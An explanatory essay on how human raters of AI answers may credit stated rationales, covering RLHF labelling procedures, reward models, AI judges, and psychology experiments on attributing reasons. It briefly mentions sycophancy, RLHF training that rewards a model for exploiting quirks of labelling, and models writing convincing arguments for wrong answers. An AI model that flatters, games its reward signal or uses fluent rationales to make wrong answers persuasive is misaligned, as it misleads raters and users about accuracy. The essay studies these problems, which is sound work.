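# How raters read reasons into AI answers, and what this does to human preference data

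## What a preference label records

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on human judgement. A rater ("annotator" or "labeler" in many papers) reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Each mark is called a preference label. The company collects many thousands of these labels and uses them to adjust the model so that it writes more answers like the ones raters chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters respond to whether an answer is right, but also to how it sounds, and in particular to signs that somebody thought it through, such as a stated reason or a tone of certainty.

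One question in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The answer key gives "bedroom". Suppose one model replies only "in the bedroom", while another gives the same reply and adds that a bedroom is a private space where a person can listen on a radio or phone without outside disturbance. The added rationale paraphrases one that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025). For the same study, GPT-4o also wrote an argument against the bedroom, which was that bedrooms are shared in many households.

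Both replies are equally correct. If a rater prefers the one with the rationale, the developer can't tell why from the label. She may have found the explanation useful, or taken it as a sign that "bedroom" was more likely to be correct, although a model could produce an equally fluent argument for the opposite. She may also have followed an instruction to favour explanations, or simply liked a fuller reply.

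A *cue* is a feature of wording that can vary without changing whether the answer is correct. Examples are the rationale in the bedroom reply, a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and the choice between "I think" and an impersonal statement. Cues can be informative. A rationale gives the rater something to check, and if a model hedged mostly when it was wrong, raters would be right to take its hedges into account. The bias arises when a cue affects the label more than that information justifies.

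A single label often cannot separate this bias from similar, better-known ones. Length bias is a preference for longer answers, whatever the extra words do. A rationale adds words, so an experimenter has to hold length constant to tell the two biases apart. Sycophancy is agreement with the user's stated beliefs, or flattery, at the expense of truth. Raters who reward it are responding to the match between answer and user, and the bedroom question contains no opinion to agree with. In the halo effect, a good impression of one quality, such as a neat layout, raises a rater's judgement of unrelated ones, such as accuracy. The bias discussed here is narrower than a halo. The reader takes the text to come from a speaker who had reasons, and credits the answer accordingly. Psychologists have long studied this inference between people.

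### How raters produce labels

The developer, or a data vendor working for it, first gathers prompts and has one or more models write two answers to each. The rater sees the prompt and both answers, consults written guidelines, and records a choice, usually on a scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 5-point scale with a tie in the middle and an 8-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, with no tie option. Anthropic, like others, then reduced the rating to a binary label for which answer won. Without a tie option, a rater comparing the two correct answers in the bedroom pair has to choose between them on something other than correctness.

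Few developers publish their guidelines for raters. The chip maker NVIDIA did, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions produced the dataset's 40,476 comparisons. Each rater first scored the two answers separately for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. The rater then compared them on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with an extra option for pairs in which neither answer was valid. Finally, the rater wrote 10 to 50 words of justification. Raters could use a search engine to check facts, but could not use AI tools.

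These guidelines do not settle which answer in the bedroom pair a rater should prefer. Correctness outranks style, but it does not separate these two answers. On clarity, raters should generally favour an answer that offers "relevant additional explanations", which favours the one with the rationale. But a rater who considers the answers tied should slightly prefer the shorter one, which is the bare reply. The label therefore depends on whether the rater finds the explanation relevant, and a rater who chooses the answer with the rationale may simply be following instructions. A tilt towards answers with reasons in such data does not by itself show that the reasons misled raters.

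Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements closest together and averaged them, discarding the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Agreement in the final set is high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89, which they attribute partly to the filtering. Such filtering removes outlying ratings but cannot remove a bias that all three raters share.

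The written justifications may not reveal what moved the rater. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found words about correctness in 49.4%, coherence in 49.5% and length or detail in 31.2%. Their lists contain no word for explanation, reasoning or confidence, so the count cannot show how often raters cited the answer's rationale. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses such justifications to train AI judges, assumes that raters must identify why one answer is better before they can choose it. But a person can prefer the more confident answer without noticing that its confidence swayed them, and then write "more accurate" as the reason.

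Some raters also have little time to check answers. A *Guardian* report, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), quotes a rater on Google's Gemini models whose time per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. Google's guidelines for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, told raters in some cases, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Google says such ratings do not directly affect its algorithms or models, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, so these accounts show the conditions some raters work under but not how much their labels affect training. A rater who cannot check a claim has little to judge it by except its wording. Lambert lists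 a related problem, prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has an outsized effect on the rater's choice, and time pressure would plausibly make it worse.

### From labels to a trained model

A language model in training writes far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers train it on the labelled pairs so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to get a higher number than the rejected one. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly.

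In the standard setup, the reward model receives the text and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. If answers with rationales win more often than answers without, a rationale can raise an answer's score, whether raters valued it as an explanation or mistook it for proof. The training signal also does not indicate whether the "chosen" answer was correct. Lambert points out that it only had to beat the other answer in the pair, and both may have been wrong.

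*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) warns that high marks from the same pool of raters who labelled the training data show only that the model has been fitted to those raters, not that their judgements capture what the researchers care about. Training also rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

### What the judgement is for

Whether a label that follows a cue is a mistake depends on what the developer wanted from the rater. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can have (extension, evidence and authority) and argues that developers rarely say which one they have in mind.

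Under extension, raters stand in for the designers and judge as the designers would if they had the time. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its designers at OpenAI wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened prospective raters partly by how often they agreed with the designers' own judgments, with a soft cut-off at 75%. On this view, a cue-driven label is wrong only where the designers would have judged differently. If they told raters to prefer relevant explanations, a label that does so is what they requested. But if they wanted raters to track the facts, then, as Coyne notes, the standards that apply to evidence also apply to the pipeline.

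When a preference label is used as evidence, the rater's judgement gives the designers a reason to believe something they did not already know. This may be a plain fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. A cue-driven label is then fairly clearly an error, because changing the wording does not change whether the dose is correct. Adding raters does not help either. Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual case for pooling judgements, requires raters who are right more often than not and whose errors are independent. If three raters each pick the correct answer 70% of the time, independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time. But if a confident tone in the wrong answer lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than any one of them alone.

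A preference label can also be evidence of what a community thinks or likes. In that case, the label should record a general taste for answers that come with reasons, and it would be odd to call that taste bias.

Raters with authority, by contrast, settle a question because of who they are. They are a random or representative sample of the public that acts as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". If such a group prefers answers that come with reasons, a designer who corrects for that preference is overruling the people whose decision it was. But if the group chose the reasoned answer because it believed the reasons made the answer more accurate, rather than because it likes reasons, its decision rests on a factual mistake that it would presumably want to know about.

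Coyne assigns factual accuracy to evidence, tone mostly to extension, and political controversy to authority. The question "which answer is better?" mixes all of these. In the bedroom pair, liking an explanation is a matter of style and believing that it makes "bedroom" more likely is a matter of accuracy, but one label records both. Coyne would therefore have developers collect a separate label for each quality. He also suspects that vague instructions explain some of the disagreement among raters. The InstructGPT guidelines, for example, called for outputs that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear by whose standard. Disagreement can be large even when the designers supply worked examples. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers made the same choice as their hired raters 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries. Each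 comparison offered four texts, so guessing would have produced 25% agreement.

### People and AI judges

Many preference labels now come from language models that developers ask to compare the two answers. Lambert reports in *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course that this practice became the default after some early debate about whether it worked. Price is an obvious reason, since he puts a human label at $1 to $10 or more and an AI label at under one cent. He also reports that the exact mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown, that no study has mapped the best balance across domains, and that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some research favours sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to AI. If labs do this, people mostly judge the items that are hardest to check, where cues would probably matter most.

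Using AI judges instead may not remove the problem. Google's guidance on such judges, which Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, lists a preference for longer answers, too much weight on grammar and formatting, and higher scores for related models. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automated preference data, agreement on 300 sampled comparisons was above 90% among AI judges, compared with close to 80% among people. But we would expect high agreement whether the judges shared good sense or the same weakness.

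Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. The claim of low bias in human data is doubtful here. Random slips by individual raters are noise, but if most raters tend to trust any answer that gives reasons, that tendency is bias in the strict sense. Some definitions of bias exclude it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any departure of the AI judge from human preferences, so an AI judge that copied a human weakness for confident prose would count as unbiased.

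"Human data" is also a loose category, and how people produce a preference can matter at least as much as the fact that people were involved. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares what a fixed budget buys from different sources. Models trained on the NVIDIA comparisons improved steadily as the budget grew. Models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences set, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, fell below the untrained baseline in every model family.

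For most models, outsiders cannot find out how raters produced the preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis showing that the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Academic papers report somewhat more, but *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of 1,603 papers, found that they often leave out raters' training, pay and level of agreement, especially in studies that evaluate models.

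## Reading a text as the work of someone with reasons

Reason attribution means taking a text to come from a speaker who had reasons. A reader who does this may infer that the text states reasons, that the AI system acted on them, and that they are good reasons.

A text states reasons if it presents a consideration as support for its conclusion. A rater can check this by reading the text. A system acted on a reason if the consideration helped produce the answer, meaning that the system would have been less likely to give that answer without it. A system can act on a reason without being conscious. A reason is good if it makes the conclusion more likely to be true.

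The talk-radio question shows how one of these can hold without the next. GPT-4o's arguments for and against the bedroom both state reasons, but they support opposite conclusions, so at most one can describe what determined the model's own answer. Suppose a model replies "in the car", explains that people mostly hear talk radio while driving, and did reach its answer through that association. It acted on the reason it gives, but the reason is bad because the person in the question has no car.

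A reason can also be good without having influenced the answer. A model that had memorised the answer key could reply "bedroom" and then add that a bedroom is private. The remark supports the answer just as well as if the model had relied on it, so a rater who checks it and finds it sound is right to give it weight, even without knowing whether the model used it.

That changes when the rater can't assess the reason herself. If an answer justifies a medication dose by how fast the kidneys clear the drug, a rater without medical training has to take the reason on trust. Trusting it seems sensible because she believes the system used that reason to work out the dose, so reason attribution could do the most damage to preference labels in cases like this.

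### The case for automatic attribution

Psychologists usually call a mental process automatic when it is unintended, efficient (it continues when attention is elsewhere) and hard to suppress. Experimenters often test efficiency by having people hold a long number in memory. A process can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The case that people automatically read reasons into machine text rests mostly on research that predates language models, and no part of it is strong enough to establish that conclusion.

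The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, from what its designer built it to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have if it is rational. He called the last approach the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program cannot trace its circuits, but can assume that it "wants" to win and predict that it will take an undefended queen. This approach takes little effort and works, which gives readers a motive to treat a chatbot the same way. But a useful strategy need not be automatic, and a chess player may adopt this one on purpose.

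Dennett also held that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs. On his view, a reader who attributes beliefs to a chatbot may be right. But even if a model has beliefs, it may not have acted on the particular reason it gave.

People take up the intentional stance with very little prompting. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle, and asked them only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, mostly people, who chased and fought each other. But the students had time to choose a story as the easiest way to describe the film, and presumably none of them believed that a triangle was angry.

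Bertram Malle's research on everyday explanation suggests why people who read an answer as intentional would also read reasons into it. People explain unintended behaviour by its causes (he slipped because the floor was wet) and intentional behaviour mostly by the agent's reasons (she took an umbrella because she thought it would rain). Answering a question looks like an intentional act, and a rationale provides an explanation for it. A reader who understands "because a bedroom is private" the way we understand the umbrella sentence takes the reason in the text to be a reason the system acted on. However, Malle's evidence comes largely from people deliberately explaining human behaviour, so it does not establish that readers make this inference unprompted.

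Work on spontaneous trait inference provides better evidence that readers go beyond a text without meaning to. In 1984 Laraine Winter and James Uleman had people memorise sentences, such as one about a secretary who solves a mystery halfway through the book. The word "clever" later helped them recall the sentence, although it did not appear there and nobody had asked what the secretary was like. This is a fairly clean test of whether the inference is unintended. Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether people still make the inference while doing a demanding second task. The inference is also about a person described in the sentence, whereas a rater who attributes reasons draws a conclusion about whoever wrote it.

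### Social responses to computers

Clifford Nass and his colleagues extended claims of this kind to machines. In their best-known experiment, from 1994, a desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them, and praised its own teaching. Students who then rated the computer on that same machine gave it higher marks than students who rated it on an identical one in another room, as if they were being polite to it. Afterwards they denied having been polite, according to *Mobile Health Interventions*, a paper on health apps that draws on this research. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded that people very commonly equate media with real life and that "thinking will not make it go away".

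Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of such experiments, in which people also applied gender stereotypes to computers and returned favours to them. They argued that people apply these social rules mindlessly, and they rejected anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to the machine, as an explanation. If they are right, people can be polite to a computer without taking it to have a mind, so the experiments don't show the attribution that the argument about raters needs.

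The politeness effect may also have faded. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants, compared with 20 in the same two conditions of the original. The original students gave a computer an average mark of 5.6 when they rated it on that computer and 4.5 when they rated it on another. In the repeat, both averages were 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, but concedes that participants may have been polite on both computers because they now assume that all computers share data.

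That computer was deliberately plain, with no voice or face, and it referred to itself as "this computer". Chatbots give readers many more humanlike cues. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, collected 395 machine outputs that people had described as humanlike or harmful, and sorted the wording into 19 types, including expressions of vulnerability. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-repeat of a 2019 experiment, reports that a conversational style still increased the sense of social presence, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

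What people believe about the other party also matters. Schechtman and colleagues found that people behave differently in conversation with a computer program than with what they believe to be a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that AI had this advantage only when the researchers labelled it as human. Feeling close to someone is different from reading reasons into what they write, but if a label can remove the advantage, people's responses do not depend only on the words.

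There is little evidence on machine text for any of the three tests. The students' denials suggest that their politeness was unintended, but the experiment was about manners, and Heyselaar could not reproduce it. Reeves and Nass asserted that the response persists even when people think about it, while the labelling results suggest that some social responses depend on what people believe. No one seems to have tested efficiency for machine-written rationales. A simple test would have raters compare answers while remembering a long number, to see whether they still prefer answers with reasons.

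### The copy-machine experiment

Nass and Moon took the idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer, whose most famous experiment is about reasons. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York. The experimenter asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages to copy. Some people heard only the request, some also heard "because I have to make copies", which added no information at a copier, and the rest heard the request with "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and large if they had fewer.

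Langer and colleagues predicted that the empty reason would work no better than no reason if people take in what they hear. They expected it to work as well as the real one if people habitually grant a favour whenever a reason comes with it.

| Request | Small favour: agreed | Large favour: agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
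| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but made no difference for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people start to think once a request takes some effort to fulfil. Popular accounts tend to leave out the result for large favours and report that any "because" will do.

Even the first column is doubtful because the numbers are so small. The empty reason raised the number of people who agreed from 9 to 14. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that across both sizes of favour the empty reason raised compliance by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. The theory depends on the contrast between small and large favours, which is 33 points with a standard error of 19. Another weakness is that an experimenter who knew the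 hypothesis ran half of the sessions.

Langer and colleagues also tried written requests, which are closer to what raters see. They mailed a pointless five-question survey to 40 physicians and to 40 people picked at random from the Manhattan telephone directory. The cover letter had either a form the researchers considered familiar (a signed request or an unsigned demand) or an unfamiliar one. Physicians returned 55% of the surveys with familiar letters and 32% of the others. The random group returned fewer of the surveys with familiar letters (20%) than of the others (37%). Langer and colleagues suggested that people in different jobs are used to different kinds of letter, which is plausible, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

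Attempts to repeat the copier experiment have had mixed results. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), Valerie Folkes found that people at copiers agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Both requests have the same form, so these people were weighing what the speaker said. Folkes did not reproduce the original result, but her conditions were not exactly the same. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

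Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, knew of only one published direct replication, which found the effect. Compared with no reason, an empty reason had an effect of 0.67 standard deviations and a real reason had an effect of 0.69, although its researchers excluded 34 of their 163 participants. In two looser replications, the effects for small requests were mostly between 0.15 and 0.22, and reached 0.43 only when Heino and colleagues counted an additional persuasion condition.

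Heino and colleagues then tested written reasons in a trial of their own, sending 280 Finnish vocational students daily text messages reminding them to wear an activity monitor. For a random half of the students, each message opened with a reason that began with "Because". Students who got reasons wore the monitor for a median of 4,808 minutes, and those who got plain reminders wore it for 4,909. The results ruled out an effect larger than about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. But all the students had already agreed to wear the monitor, and some may not have read the messages.

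An empty reason probably does sometimes help with a small request made face to face, but we can infer very little about raters from that. People can let a stranger use the copier first without believing anything she said, and they may just be polite because she took the trouble to explain. A rater is supposed to be judging the answer, which should put her closer to the large-favour condition, though a rater with 15 minutes for a long task may be closer to the small-favour one. Studies that attach empty explanations to AI outputs are a better guide than the copier study.

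### Mental language without belief

People may talk about a machine's reasons without believing that it has any. A driver who says the navigation system wants her to turn left is not claiming that it has desires. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review of research on artificial agents, which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge lack them. If raters do the same, a justification such as "it understood the question" is weak evidence that they believe the system understood anything.

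Questionnaires are a more direct measure, although respondents can still answer loosely. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) had 529 people rate the mental capacities of ChatGPT and other beings. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though not above adults. For experience (the capacity to feel), they rated it below everything except robots. The ratings did not depend on whether a news story had described language models in humanlike or computational terms. However, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment with 470 people in which presenting the models as companions did change the capacities people saw in them.

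### Attributed minds and trust

Even a sincere attribution would affect labels only if it made people trust the answer more. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested this with 410 adults in the United States. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what was supposedly ChatGPT's choice, and could then switch. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, and was right about 62% of the time. Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 for consciousness and for 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning, knowing and deciding, and ten concerned experience, such as fear and happiness.

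When the advice conflicted with their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence switched more often, by roughly three percentage points for every ten points on the scale, while those who credited it with more experience switched slightly less often. There was strong evidence against a positive relationship between switching and how much consciousness people saw in ChatGPT. But people who saw more consciousness in it reported trusting it more in general, so measuring only reported trust would have led to a different conclusion than measuring what people did.

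The objection that attributing a mind need not raise trust is therefore right about feelings and consciousness. It is wrong about reasoning, considering and knowing, which matter most here because readers assume a speaker has these capacities when they attribute reasons to it. The direction of cause is unclear, though. People may follow advice because they think ChatGPT reasons, or credit it with reasoning because they have found it useful. The advice was also only a country name with no rationale, so the experiment measured the effect of beliefs people already had about ChatGPT, not what a stated reason adds. Finally, the participants were members of the public deciding whether to change an answer, whereas raters choose between two texts.

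Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, varied the wording of product descriptions. They invented eight pairs of products and described each product twice, once in humanlike terms and once plainly. Depending on the product, the humanlike terms presented the system as thinking, acting independently, having biological parts or communicating. For each pair, participants saw one product described in humanlike terms and the other described plainly, and chose the one they would trust more. Across two studies with 954 people, participants chose the humanlike description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, a split of 51 to 49 that could easily be due to chance.

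There were exceptions. In the first study, people favoured the humanlike descriptions of recommender systems and personal assistants, which used words for thinking. In the second study, Inie and colleagues described those products with words for independent action instead, and people still favoured the humanlike version of the assistants. This suggests that the type of product mattered more than the wording. In the first study, people also preferred the plain description of drones for their own use.

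This null result counts against the idea that any hint of a mind increases trust, but it has less bearing on rationales. Participants read a product pitch and never saw the system answer anything. Inie and colleagues asked which product they would trust, but didn't ask how much of a mind they thought each product had. The humanlike wording may not have changed trust because it didn't lead participants to see more of a mind in the product. Stone's result with news stories makes this explanation fairly plausible.

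### Telling attribution from association

Raters could favour answers with reasons without attributing anything to an author. People who have read a lot will have learned that carefully explained texts tend to be better, and may simply like that style. Such associations can look like judgements about a speaker. In what psychologists call spontaneous trait transference, people who hear a speaker describe somebody else as cruel come to see the speaker as a little cruel, although the description gives them no reason to.

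An experiment could test whether raters prefer answers with rationales because they believe the model acted on those reasons or because they like the style. All raters would see the same pairs of answers, in which one answer has a rationale they cannot check. Half would be told that the model worked from those reasons, and half that a separate program, with no access to how the model chose its answer, added them afterwards. If the first group chose the answer with the rationale 65% of the time and the second group 55%, the ten-point difference would come from the belief that the model acted on its reasons. A preference for the style alone would produce no difference, because both groups read the same words.

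A null result would be harder to interpret, because the experiment is less able to detect attribution the more automatic it is. If attribution is automatic in the strong sense, raters may keep attributing reasons even after learning that the model never used them, and their choices would look the same as choices based on a preference for style.

A second experiment could avoid this problem by testing whether raters keep crediting the source. Raters would first read answers from two named models, one of which always gives reasons, and would later compare answers without reasons from both. Style could not favour either model in that comparison, so a preference for the one that used to give reasons would mean that raters had credited the model itself. That preference might still come from a good association with the model's name, as in trait transference. To check, the experimenter would tell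 some raters that the model had only passed on reasons written by other people. If raters are attributing reasons to the model, it should lose most of its credit with those who are told this.

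## Stated rationales

How much weight a rationale deserves depends on how much more often such rationales come with right answers than with wrong ones.

### When a rationale is evidence

Suppose a model answers a certain type of question correctly half the time, and gives a convincing rationale with 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 200 answers, 90 right ones and 80 wrong ones would have a convincing rationale. When a rater reads a convincing rationale, the probability that the answer is right is therefore 90/170, or about 53%, up three percentage points from 50% before reading it.

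Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of right answers with such a rationale ÷ share of wrong answers with such a rationale)

The likelihood ratio is the share of right answers that come with a convincing rationale, divided by the share of wrong answers that do. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to only 53%. A rater who responds as if convincing rationales were three times as common with right answers as with wrong ones uses a ratio of 3 and arrives at 75%. Her bias is the difference of 22 percentage points.

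The ratio in this calculation is how often a rater finds rationales for right answers convincing, divided by how often she finds rationales for wrong answers convincing. If a model can write an equally convincing case for any answer, the ratio is 1 and a rationale gives her no evidence that the answer is right, however convincing it sounds. The ratio also depends on the reader. An expert might find only 30% of the rationales for wrong answers convincing. Her ratio is then 3, and she is right to raise her confidence in the answer to 75%. A layperson who does the same after reading the same rationale may be biased, because she may find rationales for wrong answers just as convincing as those for right ones.

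A convincing rationale can deserve more weight when a rater compares two answers than when they judge one. Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, and only one has a convincing rationale. With the same percentages, the answer with the rationale has about a 69% chance of being right, because the model fails to produce a convincing rationale twice as often when it is wrong (20% against 10%). This holds only if the other answer lacks a rationale because the model could not produce a convincing one. In the bedroom pair, one model may write shorter replies in general, in which case the missing rationale is not evidence that its answer is wrong.

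In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much ordinary readers learn from explanations. Each of 301 people in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

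Steyvers and colleagues scored readers by how often they gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the explanations did not convey much of the information available in the models. The rater in the worked example, who can only sort rationales into convincing and unconvincing, would score 0.55 (counting ties as half), which is close to the real readers' scores.

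A further experiment with 179 of these people varied the explanation's length and how certain it sounded. The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, in about 9 words. Short explanations added a rationale and had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones had 64 to 115. Adding a short rationale raised people's confidence in the answer, and lengthening it raised their confidence further. The evidence for both effects was strong. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, was above 100 for adding the rationale and 25 for lengthening it.

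The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favours no difference. On the multiple-choice questions, people who read ordinary explanations were already overconfident, so the added confidence did not offset excessive caution. This is good evidence that lay readers treat a rationale as informative when it gives them almost no information. However, the longer explanations also contained more reasons, so this evidence cannot separate the effect of reasons from the effect of length. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), readers were also slightly more likely to choose the longer of two arguments.

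Most of these people could not have answered the exam questions themselves. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People might be harder to sway on questions about everyday life.

### Arguments about everyday questions

Palta and colleagues, whose study supplied the bedroom rationale, tested this with 50 questions from CommonsenseQA and 50 from Social IQa, a test about how people feel and act in social situations. For each question, they used the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. They had GPT-4o write one rationale for each answer and one against it, each at most two sentences long, and told it to argue for the assigned side "no matter what" and to be creative if necessary.

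The raters were educated, English-speaking people in the United States, paid 15 dollars an hour. They rated one answer at a time on a five-point scale: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely, very likely. Each answer appeared with the rationale in favour, the rationale against, or both, and got five ratings in each condition, for 3,000 ratings in total. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) had already collected the ratings without any rationale for another purpose, in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*.

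| Rationale shown | Social IQa: correct | Social IQa: wrong | CommonsenseQA: correct | CommonsenseQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| In favour | 3.84 (-0.26) | 2.81 (+0.47) | 3.91 (-0.44) | 2.86 (+0.45) |
| Against | 2.72 (-1.39) | 1.85 (-0.49) | 3.28 (-1.08) | 1.96 (-0.45) |
| Both | 3.36 (-0.75) | 2.39 (+0.05) | 3.70 (-0.65) | 2.24 (-0.17) |

Rationales against an answer lowered its rating, most of all when the answer was correct. Rationales in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of correct ones, so the average rating hardly changed (+0.1 on Social IQa and 0.0 on CommonsenseQA). The evidence is weaker for Social IQa, where a test of whether favourable rationales changed the distribution of ratings fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.069).

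For preference data, the gap between correct and wrong answers probably matters more than either shift alone. Correct answers to the Social IQa questions scored 1.76 points higher than wrong ones without rationales, but only 1.03 points higher when both had a favourable rationale. On CommonsenseQA, the gap shrank from 1.94 to 1.05. Models now routinely explain their answers, and in this experiment favourable explanations brought the scores of right and wrong answers closer together.

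A rationale still would not have raised most wrong answers to the level of correct ones. A wrong CommonsenseQA answer with an argument in its favour averaged 2.86, far below the 4.35 of a correct answer with none. If these ratings carry over to comparisons, a rationale would mainly change labels for pairs that were already close. The ratings also suggest that a rater who cared only about plausibility, not helpfulness, would prefer the bare reply in the bedroom pair.

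Some shifts were justified, since a rationale can remind a rater of a circumstance she had overlooked. Also, "wrong" means only that an answer differs from the answer key. In the earlier study, Palta and colleagues found that for 22.4% of the questions, the answer people rated most plausible was not the one in the key.

The experiment also doesn't show that people give weight to reasons automatically. The instructions told raters to take the explanation "into consideration", so a rater who thought it was irrelevant may have adjusted her rating just to comply.

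### Why correct answers lost ground

Oddly, an argument for a correct answer can make it seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to say as much as is needed and no more. If someone bothers to argue that an obvious answer is "plausible", listeners may conclude that it is at most plausible. One question describes a teacher at a piano explaining a song to her students and asks where they are. GPT-4o's rationale called the correct answer, the music room, "plausible" because schools usually keep their pianos there, and the average rating fell by a full point.

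Research on persuasion shows that weak support for a claim can make people believe it less. Brown University (2011) reported experiments in which people given weak evidence for a prediction considered it less likely than people given no evidence. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her co-authors modelled a similar effect, in which faint praise harms its subject, using a version of Bayes' theorem that accounts for what the speaker left unsaid. A weak argument can be more likely to be offered when its conclusion is false than when it is true. The likelihood ratio is then below 1, and the listener is right to lower her estimate that the conclusion is true.

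*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested whether the effect depends on what people expect of the speaker. In the game, contestants could see five sticks but could show a judge only one. Some contestants wanted the judge to believe that the sticks averaged more than five inches, and others wanted the judge to believe the opposite. Before taking the role of judge, each of the 723 participants said which stick a contestant would choose to show.

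About two-thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a stick only an inch beyond the midpoint, they moved away from the contestant's claim, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The rest averaged 50.1, so the weak evidence did not turn them against the claim. This supports the mechanism Palta and colleagues propose, but they did not ask their own raters what they expected of the source.

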